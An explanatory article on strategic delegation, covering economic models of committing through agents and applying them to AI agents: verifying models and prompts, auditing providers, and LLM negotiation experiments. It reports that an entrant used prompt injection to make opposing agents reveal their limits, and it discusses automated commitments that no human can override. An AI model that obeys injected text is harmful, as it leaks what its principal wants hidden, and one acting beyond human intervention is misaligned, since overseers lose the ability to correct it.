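# Strategic delegation and AI agents: where the analogy holds and how it conflicts with alignment

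## Why would anyone choose an agent who wants something different?

In strategic delegation, a person, firm or state (the principal) hands a decision to an agent whose preferences differ from its own, in order to change how rivals behave. The agent, which can be a human or an AI system, pursues an assigned objective that may differ from what the principal wants. The idea developed in the economics of bargaining and of competition between firms, where the agents were lawyers, insurers, generals and company managers.

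A principal may prefer an agent who wants something different when a rival is watching. Most of the economics of agency, however, treats such a difference as a drawback. In the usual model, as Bloomfield explains for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2021), employees would rather shirk, so owners design pay to make profitable work worth the employees' while. In that model, the ideal agent wants exactly what the principal wants.

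In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that it can be rational "to select irrational partners or agents". Extortionists employ thugs and sadists, and governments conspicuously give authority to commanders whose motives everyone knows, because such agents will carry out a threat that has failed to deter, even when the principal would not. In one of Schelling's milder examples, a motorist's threat to sue over a dented car is weak, but an insurance company's is strong because the company has a reputation to maintain for the next accident.

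Agents like these commit the principal to a course of action by making departure from it impossible or by leaving the principal worse off for departing. A commitment is credible when others believe the principal will keep it. Schelling illustrated this with a small game in which Column moves first, choosing I or II, and Row answers with i or ii. A bystander has no say but receives a payoff that depends on their choices.

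| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Answer i | Row 5, Column 3, bystander 2 | Row 0, Column 2, bystander 1 |
| Answer ii | Row 0, Column 4, bystander 1 | Row 1, Column 5, bystander 0 |

If Row keeps the decision, Row will answer I with i and II with ii. Column foresees this and plays II, so Row gets 1. If Row instead irrevocably gives the decision to the bystander, who does better from i whatever Column has done, Column will get 3 from I and 2 from II. Column therefore plays I, and Row gets 5. Even if Row had to pay the bystander's 2 out of this, Row would have 3 left. Delegation works here because the bystander, unlike Row, prefers i even after II, which doesn't require the bystander to be fierce or mad.

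### Two firms that choose quantities

*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) applies the argument to business. Suppose a firm is considering entering a monopolist's market. After entry, the monopolist would earn more by accommodating the entrant than by fighting it. A profit-maximizing monopolist would therefore accommodate, and the entrant, expecting this, comes in. If the entrant can see that the monopolist's managers prefer to fight, it stays out, and the monopolist earns more than it would if its managers aimed to maximize profit.

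The same thing happens, less dramatically, between two established firms that make the same product and choose their outputs at the same moment (economists call this Cournot competition). Let the price minus the unit cost be 12 minus total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), leaving the manager's salary aside. For any given q₂, profit is highest at

q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2.

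This is firm 1's reaction function, and firm 2's is the same with the firms swapped. A profit-maximizing manager makes half a unit less for every extra unit the rival makes, so the function slopes downward. The two functions intersect only where each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. That pair of outputs is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

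Now firm 1's owner appoints a manager who values each unit sold at 3 beyond the profit on it. This manager maximizes q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + 3q₁, just as if unit costs were 3 lower, and so has the reaction function

q₁ = (15 − q₂)/2.

Firm 2's reaction function has not moved, and the two firms' reaction functions now cross where firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. The margin on each unit falls from 4 to 3, but firm 1's profit rises to 18 while firm 2's drops to 9. Firm 1 gains because its manager will produce heavily in any case, so firm 2 does best by producing less.

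If firm 2's owner offers no bonus, firm 1's owner does best with a bonus of 3. But firm 2's owner can offer a bonus too. With bonuses b₁ and b₂, firm 1 produces (12 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3 and earns a margin of (12 − b₁ − b₂)/3. Firm 1's profit is the product of the two, and it is highest when b₁ = 3 − b₂/4. By symmetry, firm 2's owner does best with b₂ = 3 − b₁/4, and both equations hold when each bonus is 2.4.

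| Bonuses (firm 1, firm 2) | Outputs | Price minus unit cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| 2.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |
| 0, 2.4 | 3.2, 5.6 | 3.2 | 10.24, 17.92 |

So each owner gains by appointing such a manager, but when both do, both end up worse off than if neither had. Neither can escape alone, because an owner who goes back to a plain profit-maximizer while the other keeps the bonus sees profit fall from 11.52 to 10.24. Buyers get more goods at a lower price. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, described the general result as closer to perfect competition. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found the same and added that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are uncertain about costs beforehand, and more when the two firms' costs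 move together.

The mutual loss depends on the kind of contract the owners can write. In 1991, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied delegation with public contracts richer than a flat bonus per unit. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* recounts their finding that play through delegates can support a much wider range of outcomes in a game played only once, including cooperative ones.

### Why price competition reverses the direction

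If the firms set prices instead of quantities, an owner wants a less aggressive manager. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical goods that cost nothing to make, and the number of units each firm sells is 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Firm 1's profit is p₁(4 − p₁ + p₂), and its reaction function is p₁ = (4 + p₂)/2. This one slopes upward, because when a rival raises its price, a firm profits by raising its own. If both managers maximize profit, each firm charges 4 and earns 16.

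Let firm 1's owner appoint a manager who counts every sale as a loss of 3. The reaction function becomes p₁ = (7 + p₂)/2, and the prices settle at 6 and 5. Firm 1 earns 18. Firm 2, which has done nothing, earns 25, because it undercuts a rival that has become expensive. When both owners choose the best penalty, it comes to 4 per sale, both prices are 8, and each firm earns 32. (Customers in this example never stop buying however high the prices go, which makes the gain look larger than it would be in a real market.)

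The two cases differ in how the rival responds. When firms compete on quantity, a rival responds to aggression by producing less, so an aggressive manager raises the owner's profit. When they compete on price, a rival responds to a price cut with its own, so the owner does better with a manager who is reluctant to cut. Fershtman and Judd accordingly found that owners reward managers for production by more than its marginal profit under quantity competition and by less under price competition. Sklivas found that price-setting firms ended up closer to collusion, so the owners all gain and customers pay more.

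The rule of thumb has exceptions. *Incentive pay and rent in oligopoly* (Vetter, 2020) showed that owners of quantity-setting firms may want to penalize sales rather than reward them if the price of their inputs varies. An agent whose goals differ from the owner's in the wrong way can be worse than no agent, and choosing the right difference requires a fairly good model of how the rival, and apparently the supplier, will respond.

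### What the result rests on

Firm 1 earns its profit of 18 only if firm 2 learns what firm 1's manager is pursuing before choosing its own output, the objective then stays fixed, and the manager pursues it reliably.

The owner has an incentive to change the manager's objective later. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would earn the most by producing 4.5, for a profit of 20.25, so its owner would like to tell the manager to do that. Green's *Commitments with Third Parties* analyzes the bargaining version of this problem. The agent helps only if the principal can cut off further communication with the agent or cut the agent off from the opponent. If all three can keep talking and bargaining, the principal does no better than without an agent.

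Reliability mattered in a laboratory experiment. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann let people playing owners choose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a sales bonus. The owners rarely chose the bonus, and they were right not to, because managers with unequal contracts did not produce the equilibrium quantities. In the example above, if firm 2's manager keeps producing 4 units, firm 1's manager with a bonus of 3 produces 5.5, and firm 1's profit falls from 16 to 13.75.

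Other experiments fit the theory better. Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, paired a profit-maximizing private owner with a public owner who cared about welfare, and found that both put the predicted weight on sales when a robot manager carried out the contract. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, cite a 2016 experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in which owners made their managers more aggressive by paying them less when competitors' profits were higher. The evidence is mixed, but delegation failed in the experiment by Huck and colleagues because of how people played once they had their contracts, not because owners misunderstood their own interests.

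### Can a secret contract commit anyone?

Economists have argued longest over whether the rival must see the agent's objective. Most contracts are private. Suppose firm 2 cannot see what firm 1's manager is paid for. Then firm 2's output cannot depend on the contract, and firm 1's owner can do no better than to have the manager maximize profit, taking firm 2's output as given. Firm 2 can work this out, so each firm again produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16, as if neither had delegated.

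*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) established the general result that unobservable contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game, provided that everyone knows some contract solves the ordinary problems of agency and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. An owner may then have to include certain terms in the contract simply to share risk or to get the manager to work, and as a side effect those terms can commit the manager to a way of behaving towards rivals.

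Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, replied by looking at different games, in which the players move in sequence and the rival can see that there is a delegate but not what the contract contains. In their main example, player 1 makes player 2 either a low offer ($1 for player 2 and $5 for player 1) or a high offer ($5 for player 2 and $1 for player 1). If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would like to threaten to refuse the low offer, but $1 is better than nothing, so the threat isn't credible and player 1 makes the low offer.

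Now player 2 can hire a delegate, at a total cost below $4. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, while a weak contract pays for accepting either. When player 1 meets a delegate, player 1 should offer low only if the chance of a weak contract is at least one in five. But player 2 would have no reason to pay for a weak delegate, because player 2 could accept the low offer in person for free. If player 1 reasons this way, which game theorists call forward induction, player 1 concludes that the contract must be tough and offers high.

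Koçkesen and Ok proved that this holds broadly. Suppose a game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium in which the rival plays sensibly at every stage and the principal does better than without delegation. If hiring is cheap enough, the principal will delegate, and gain by it, in every equilibrium that passes their test for reasonable beliefs. When one firm picks its output first and the other follows, for example, the leader has no use for a delegate, but the follower does. In the market above, a leader would produce 6, leaving the follower to produce 3 and earn a profit of 9. A delegate who would flood the market unless the leader kept to 4 could raise the follower's profit to 16. Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential games in which both sides can sign such contracts.

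The two results are compatible. Koçkesen and Ok agree with Katz that a secret contract changes nothing in games with simultaneous moves and a single Nash equilibrium, including the quantity game worked through here. In sequential games, their argument depends on the rival's willingness to draw inferences from the hiring of a delegate. These games also have equilibria in which nobody delegates, and Koçkesen and Ok have to argue that the beliefs behind them are unreasonable. They acknowledge that experiments on forward induction, the kind of inference they rely on, have given mixed results. They also assume that the principal and the delegate cannot freely renegotiate once play has begun, and say that such renegotiation would destroy the commitment even if the rival could see the contract.

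In 2006 the United States began requiring public companies to disclose in more detail how they paid their executives, which let economists study what happens when contracts become more visible. Bloomfield's *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (2021) reports that firms with large market shares that competed on quantity then added revenue-based pay for their chief executives. Their markets moved towards higher spending on production and lower margins, much as in the third row of the table of bonuses. In a 2018 dissertation on the same rule change, Bloomfield reported that smaller firms and firms that competed on price did not respond in this way, and that ordinary agency theory did not seem to explain the pattern. This is probably the best field evidence that visibility matters, but it comes from a single reform and depends heavily on correctly classifying firms as competing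 on quantity or price.

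## Can a rival check an AI agent's objective, and trust that it will not be rewritten?

Using software seems to remove a weakness of delegating to people, because a rival can, at least in principle, read a program, but it can't read a manager's mind and can seldom see the manager's contract. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might serve as credible commitment devices, because they can act on complicated conditions that ordinary contracts tend to leave out.

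Game theorists worked out the ideal case decades ago with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the others before it acts. McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) all described versions of one example, which *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose their actions themselves both defect.

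Now let each player submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

The two quantity-setting firms could use the same trick. Suppose each submits a program that produces 3 units if the rival's program is an exact copy and 4 units otherwise. Two copies produce 6 units between them, as a monopolist would, and each firm earns 18. A firm that submits a different program faces 4 units and can earn at most 16. When both owners hired sales-loving managers, each earned 11.52. (Customers, of course, do worse out of the programs.)

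The exact-copy program is fragile because one stray character in either program ends the cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that agents built for different organizations will often need different code anyway. Oesterheld's 2019 program avoids the problem because it can cooperate with a program that shares none of its code. It cooperates with 1% probability, and otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever if the 1% didn't give each level of simulation a small chance of stopping at "cooperate". The chain ends after 99 simulations on average, and the answer passes back up to the top. A program that always defects gets only 1.03 on average against this one, so its owner would do better to submit one that cooperates.

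The method is hard to extend to three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls "a hydra of simulations". Cooperation is also not the only equilibrium. Two programs that always defect form another, and Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms ended up defecting.

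All of this assumes that the program a player reads is the one that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that program games run into difficulty when players cannot fully inspect the code or when someone can modify it afterwards. Agents built on language models have both problems.

### What would the rival have to inspect?

In the programs above, a few lines of code determine what the agent will do. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read its objective from them as firm 2 could read a bonus of 3 in a contract. A rival could run the model and watch what it does, much as Oesterheld's program does with its opponent. But the result depends on the tools the agent can use and on the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), so the same model may bargain softly under one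 prompt and hard under another.

Some designs check several parts of an agent together. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks an agent from running unless its model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt match approved versions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. It can show a rival that the prompt is still the approved one, but the owner would also have to reveal what the prompt says. The design exists only as a simulation, in which the check runs once, when a request first arrives. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) uses secure hardware to produce a report that covers the agent's code, model, fine-tuning, policy and user inputs together.

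Most customers reach a model through an API, a connection to someone else's servers that returns only text, so they can't always be sure which model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 connections sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test meant to recognize the advertised model. On one medical benchmark, a Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Unofficial resellers are presumably the worst case, and a test like this gives only probabilistic evidence. But a commitment requires the model to stay the same, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller who passes once may serve a different model later.

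*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways for outsiders to detect that a provider has substituted one model for another. Text classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a compressed version of itself. A statistical comparison of outputs became useless when the substitute supplied only a fifth of the answers. A provider can also recognize an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method then available could reliably catch a determined provider.

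Auditing has improved since. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. A provider's ordinary settings shift all the scores together. When a substitute model is used, a few answers still look unusually surprising after the audit corrects for that shift. An audit of 200 requests costs under 16 US cents, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. When a substitute supplied a tenth of the answers, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. In one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the audit almost never caught it.

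This still falls well short of what firm 2 needs. The auditor must have the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models. The audit also counts a provider's default system prompt as legitimate variation, so it isn't a test of instructions. (One provider that openly inserted its own prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A changed prompt can evidently set off the alarm, but the auditor would not learn what had changed.)

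A verifier can learn more if the provider cooperates. A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and verifier share the seed that fixes these random choices, so the verifier can rerun the model and should get nearly the same text. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method detected a heavily compressed model within 300 tokens with no extra overhead for the provider. However, the verifier needs the model's weights and the entire input. If firm 2 did the checking, it would read all of firm 1's instructions, including the worst deal firm 1 would accept.

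With cryptographic proofs, the verifier does not need the weights, but the proofs have been very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) saves time by proving only a sample of the calculation. The provider commits to the intermediate results of the whole calculation before learning which pieces it must prove. For one run of a model with 70 billion weights, proving 5 of 163 pieces took 21 minutes and checking the proof took 46 seconds. The chance of catching a single false piece was 3 in 161, so an auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it.

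Other methods need much less computation but offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a provider can commit to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove one for a model with 7 billion weights. The speedup comes from replacing standard cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones. *TensorCommitments* (2026) audits selected layers of a model and adds less than 1% to the provider's work on some recent open models.

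Secure hardware may be the most practical option. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% on a busy server. But the provider has to adopt the hardware, and the rival has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that such hardware is usually unavailable for models accessed through a cloud API, and that an agent running on it can still silently acquire new tools.

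Costs are falling, and a firm may soon be able to prove cheaply that a particular model ran with a particular prompt. But as Lim and Yong write, a cryptographic commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". It doesn't bind an objective either, so the rival still has to work out from the model and the prompt how the agent will behave. That is easy for a trading program that maximizes a stated formula and much harder for a language model told to "be firm on price".

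### What a secret change does to the two firms

Even if inspection works perfectly, firm 1's owner still has an incentive to change the agent's objective afterward, and with software the owner can do so secretly. In the earlier example, going back to the profit objective once firm 2 has seen the bonus and settled on 3 units raises firm 1's profit from 18 to 20.25.

If firm 2 expects the change, it disregards what it saw and produces 4 units, and the advantage is gone.

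| Firm 2 expects | Firm 1's owner | Outputs (firm 1, firm 2) | Profits (firm 1, firm 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | keeps the bonus | 6, 3 | 18, 9 |
| No change | secretly restores profit | 4.5, 3 | 20.25, 13.5 |
| A change | keeps the bonus | 5.5, 4 | 13.75, 10 |
| A change | secretly restores profit | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |

Whatever firm 2 expects, the owner earns more by restoring the profit objective. If the owner intends to keep the bonus but can't prove it, they earn 13.75, which is the worst outcome and less than the 16 available without delegation.

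The proof doesn't have to be perfect. Let r be the probability that firm 2 puts on a secret change. Firm 2 then responds to firm 1's average output and produces 3 + r units. An owner who really does keep the bonus earns

(6 − r/2)(3 − r/2).

This falls from 18 when r is 0 to 13.75 when r is 1, dropping below 16 once r passes about 0.46. So in this example a check is worth having if it brings the rival's suspicion below that level. A spot check that catches some changes might do that, provided the owner loses something when caught.

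### Who can change a deployed agent?

A hired manager knows the terms of the contract with the owner, can refuse new ones, and can sue over an unpaid bonus. A manager whose pay depends on sales also has a reason to resist going back to a profit objective. Changing the terms therefore takes some time, and someone besides the owner usually knows about it.

Three parties typically determine how an AI agent behaves. The user sets the task and its limits. The deployer, often a company that builds a product on someone else's model, writes the system prompt and chooses the tools and the model version. The model provider controls the model's weights and runtime settings. Any of the three can change the agent's behavior without its consent, often by editing a line of text. The deployer can also show inspectors a copy with a hard-line prompt while a copy with a different prompt does the bargaining.

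Firm 2 has to trust firm 1's suppliers as well as firm 1, because some changes happen without the principal's knowledge. Mei and colleagues note that honest providers choose sampling settings and add default prompts, usually without documenting them. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider may reroute requests to another model because the first is busy. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that degraded its model's answers for weeks before anyone detected it.

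Divided control could also help, however. An outside host could hold the agent's prompt and refuse to change it until the deal is done, which would cut the owner off from the agent, as Green's bargaining result requires. The owner could then prove more about the agent than an employer can about a manager, since nobody can prevent a person's intentions from changing. The rival would need to trust the host, which would be easier if the owner weren't the only one paying it.

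### Can a rival respond to an objective it never saw?

Firm 2 might not need to inspect anything if it can learn from how firm 1's agent plays. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter a figure, such as a production cost, into their own software agent. The agents then play the same game against each other many times. Each agent is a regret-minimizing learner, meaning that over a long run it does about as well as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. The paper examines whether users benefit from lying to their own agents.

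A user often gains by misreporting to their own agent. In the paper's example of two firms choosing quantities, each firm has a true unit cost of 1/2 and earns 1/36 if both users are honest. If one user declares a cost of 3/8, that firm's agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. When both users choose their best lie, each declares 2/5 and each firm earns 1/50. Understating the cost works like the sales bonus, so this is the earlier example in different units. If the quantities are multiplied by 24, the profits become 16, 18 and 11.52.

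The rival's agent never sees the declared cost and responds only to output over repeated rounds. Katz's argument that a secret contract does not commit anyone was about a single encounter, whereas here repetition substitutes for disclosure.

Lying doesn't always leave both users worse off. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, a player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and both users do better by lying than they would by being honest. In games like matching pennies, where one side wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, each user gains by lying if the other is honest, but once both have chosen their best lies, they earn the same as if both had been honest.

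Auctions show how much depends on the rules. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and a person bidding directly can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated two learning agents whose users valued the item at 1 and 0.5. The first agent came to win nearly every auction, but paid about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if the other agent had bid its user's full value. The losing agent earns nothing from any bid up to 0.5, so it has no reason to settle on 0.5 and its bids stay spread out below that.

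This gives users a reason to exaggerate, because an agent that overestimates the item's value serves its user better than an accurate one. A user who values the item at 0.4 and says so will lose to a rival at 0.5. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 per auction.

In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, users do best by telling their agents their true values. The agents' bids settle near the lower of the two users' values, so the users in effect face the second-price rule that the second-price auction was supposed to give them. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for agents that rarely repeat bids with a poor record, and only if the agents' play settles down. The result fails when the auction sells two advertising slots at once. One user then gains by exaggerating as much as possible while the other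 understates a little. The auctioneer gets 11% of the value and the users keep the rest. With honest reports, the auctioneer would get 31%.

In both papers, users make their declarations once and never change them. If firm 1's user restored the true cost after the rival's agent had settled on 3 units, firm 1 would earn 20.25 per round, but only until the rival's agent learned to produce 4 again. Secret rewriting should therefore earn less against a rival that keeps learning, though a user who switched back and forth might do better than this suggests. Learning also takes time. The simulated auction in which the winner paid 0.27 ran for five million rounds, so learning would not help two firms negotiating a single merger.

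### Do language-model agents give way to a hard line?

In a one-off negotiation, disclosing a hard-line instruction helps only if the other side's agent reads it and concedes more because of it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on negotiating agents, invited 253 people to write prompts for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents then conducted about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with more dominant prompts got better terms when they reached a deal, while warmer agents reached deals more often. The other side experienced a tough agent's manner but was not shown its instructions, so the experiment did not test the effect of disclosure.

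The entrant that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, text written so that the other model obeys it as an instruction, to make opponents reveal what they would accept. This is a kind of inspection, but it exposes limits the owner wants to hide and doesn't assure the rival that the owner won't change them.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of disclosure in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had agents bargain over a car, with payoffs running from 0 for walking away to 1 for the ideal deal. When they told the seller's agent what the buyer cared about most, the buyer's average payoff rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of the gain that a shrewd seller should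 have made. The seller's reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it mostly used them to accommodate the buyer. Final prices followed the first price named far more closely than they followed either side's preferences.

However, these were the buyer's real preferences, not a hard line adopted for the other side to see. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) comes closer to a commitment, with prompts that tell a model the other party has signed a binding contract to take a certain action and faces heavy penalties for breaking it. Such a contract still differs from an instruction that its author can delete. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates the effects of a firm's choice of model, provider and prompt over 2,160 negotiations, but it varies what a firm tells its own agent, not what the other side can read.

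No one seems to have published a direct test of whether disclosing a hard-line instruction moves the other side. The car negotiations suggest that the result might not match the theory. An agent that concedes whenever it learns what the other side wants might yield to the other side's tough instruction even if its own owner could have told it that the instruction was a bluff.

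## What happens when instructions can be revised and agents act very fast?

Suppose a seller and a buyer are dividing 100. The buyer makes a single offer, and if the seller's side refuses, both get nothing. The seller sends an agent with an instruction to refuse anything below 70. A buyer who believes the instruction will stand offers 70 and keeps 30. But if the buyer offers 40, the seller would rather have 40 than nothing and so would like to tell the agent to accept. A buyer who expects the seller to change the instruction can offer as little as 1, because the seller prefers even that to nothing.

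Economists call such a change renegotiation. Firm 1's owner secretly restored the profit objective to exploit a rival that had believed in the bonus. Here the buyer never believed the instruction, and the seller changes it only to limit the damage.

Requiring a hired agent's consent does little to stop the seller from revising the contract. If the contract pays the agent 5 for refusing a low offer of 40, the seller can pay the agent 6 to accept it and still keep 34. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) make the general argument in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. Such a contract influences the rival by making the agent do something unprofitable in a situation that is not supposed to arise. If it does arise, the principal and the agent can both gain by cancelling the contract, so the contract has no effect on the rival if nothing hinders them from doing so.

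### What can hold a contract in place

Economists therefore looked for things that might hinder renegotiation. In Dewatripont (1988), *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, an established firm signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The competitor sees the contract and decides whether to enter, and only then can the firm and the workers change it. If the firm and the workers know the same facts, they agree to cut production once the competitor has entered, so the contract doesn't deter entry. The contract can still deter entry if one side has private information by then. For example, the firm might claim that demand is weak to get better terms, and the workers may have no way to offer a cut that appeals to the firm only when the claim is true. Production then stays high, and a competitor that expects this may stay out.

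Gerratana and Koçkesen get a similar effect when one party to the contract cannot see the rival's move. In their example, a bargainer will receive either a low offer worth 1 or a high offer worth 3, and gets 0 by refusing. Beforehand, the bargainer promises to pay a third party 1 if it accepts an offer and 0 if it refuses. Accepting a low offer would then leave the bargainer with 0, the same as refusing, so its threat to refuse is believable. The rival therefore makes the high offer, and the bargainer keeps 2 after paying the third party, instead of the 1 it would have received without the contract.

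If the low offer came anyway, the bargainer would want to renegotiate, perhaps by promising the third party half a unit in return for permission to accept. But the third party can't see the offer. It suspects that the offer was high and that the bargainer is trying to avoid paying the full 1, so it refuses to renegotiate. This result holds only if the offer stays unverifiable even after the game ends. It also depends on the game, and Gerratana and Koçkesen give another example in which renegotiation removes the whole advantage even though the third party still can't see the offer.

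Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, allow more room for renegotiation. Two principals each announce a contract with an agent and can then change it secretly, both before and after the agent learns private information. The agents then act simultaneously. The announcements can still influence the other side, depending on how each agent's best action responds to the other's and on whether the other agent's actions directly help or hurt the principal. Caillaud and colleagues found that in their model the announcements have an effect only because renegotiation is possible. Presumably this is because the announced contract remains in force unless the agent agrees to something else, which limits the secret deals a principal can make.

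Time can also be an obstacle to renegotiation. In Bester and Sákovics (2000), *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, a seller's intermediary can interrupt the talks with a buyer to renegotiate with the seller, but the cost of the delay preserves some of the commitment. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from delegating. Gabrielsen and Roth (2004), in *Delegated bargaining and competition*, interpret the result to mean that delegation keeps its benefit as long as renegotiation costs something.

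Suppose that in the single-offer example, changing the instruction costs the seller 5. An instruction to hold out for 70 fails, because the buyer can offer 6 and the seller will pay 5 to change the instruction and accept. An instruction to hold out for 5 works, because no smaller offer is worth the cost of changing the instruction. The most the seller can gain from an instruction in this example is therefore the cost of revising it.

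### Instructions that cost nothing to change

Revising an AI agent's instructions costs the owner almost nothing, because the owner can edit the prompt without the agent's consent. The owner can usually also read the whole negotiation in the agent's logs, which removes the ignorance that kept the contract from being revised in Gerratana and Koçkesen's example.

An owner could try to restore some ignorance, for instance by arranging to see only the final result and not the offers. But in that example the uninformed party stood firm because it suspected a lie. If the agent is known to report truthfully, its owner can ask what the offer was.

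Speed can make up for this. Suppose the buyer's offer expires before the seller is sure to notice it, and let q be the chance that the seller steps in to accept it in time. Against an agent told to hold out for m, the buyer can offer 70 or whatever m is and keep 100 − m. Or the buyer can offer almost nothing and get about 100 with probability q. The buyer concedes if

100 − m > 100q.

An instruction to hold out for 70 therefore works only if the chance of a timely intervention is below 30%. If the chance is 90%, the agent can hold out for no more than 10.

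But the buyer can often decide how long an offer stands. A buyer who meets a stubborn agent at night can keep the offer of 40 open until the owner wakes up. So speed mainly helps where the opportunity closes quickly, as in an auction or a financial market, or where nobody can undo what the agent has done.

### When nobody can call the agent back

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* concludes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives principals a further reason to hand decisions to AI agents. Its main example is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, an automated system that the Soviet Union developed to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Leaders who survived a first strike might see no point in retaliating, and an attacker might count on that, but dead leaders can't call off an automated launch. The lack of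 human control also makes such a system very hard to stop after a false alarm, and that mistake could start a nuclear war.

Keeping a person nearby doesn't necessarily solve the problem. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated US missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. In the bargaining example, q is the chance that someone actually steps in, which can be low even when there is an override button. A rival who knows that operators defer to the machine will treat its threats as firm.

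The same credibility would also help extortionists. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that ransomware works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment, and that AI-controlled weapons could let a state back complicated demands with credible threats. It recommends keeping humans in the loop in high-stakes settings and designing agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. Both measures would make mistakes easier to correct but weaken useful deterrents as well as dangerous ones.

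### Two agents that both demand 60 percent

So far only one side has had a stubborn agent. DiGiovanni considers what happens when both sides have one in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Two AIs contest some resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. After one AI does this, the other takes a while to verify it.

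If the first AI locks and the second finishes checking before making its own choice, the second does best to accept 40%. If the second locks first, the shares are reversed. But if both lock before either has finished checking, each discovers too late that the other has made the same demand, and neither successor can back down. The outcome depends on whether the gap between the two locks is longer than the time it takes to check.

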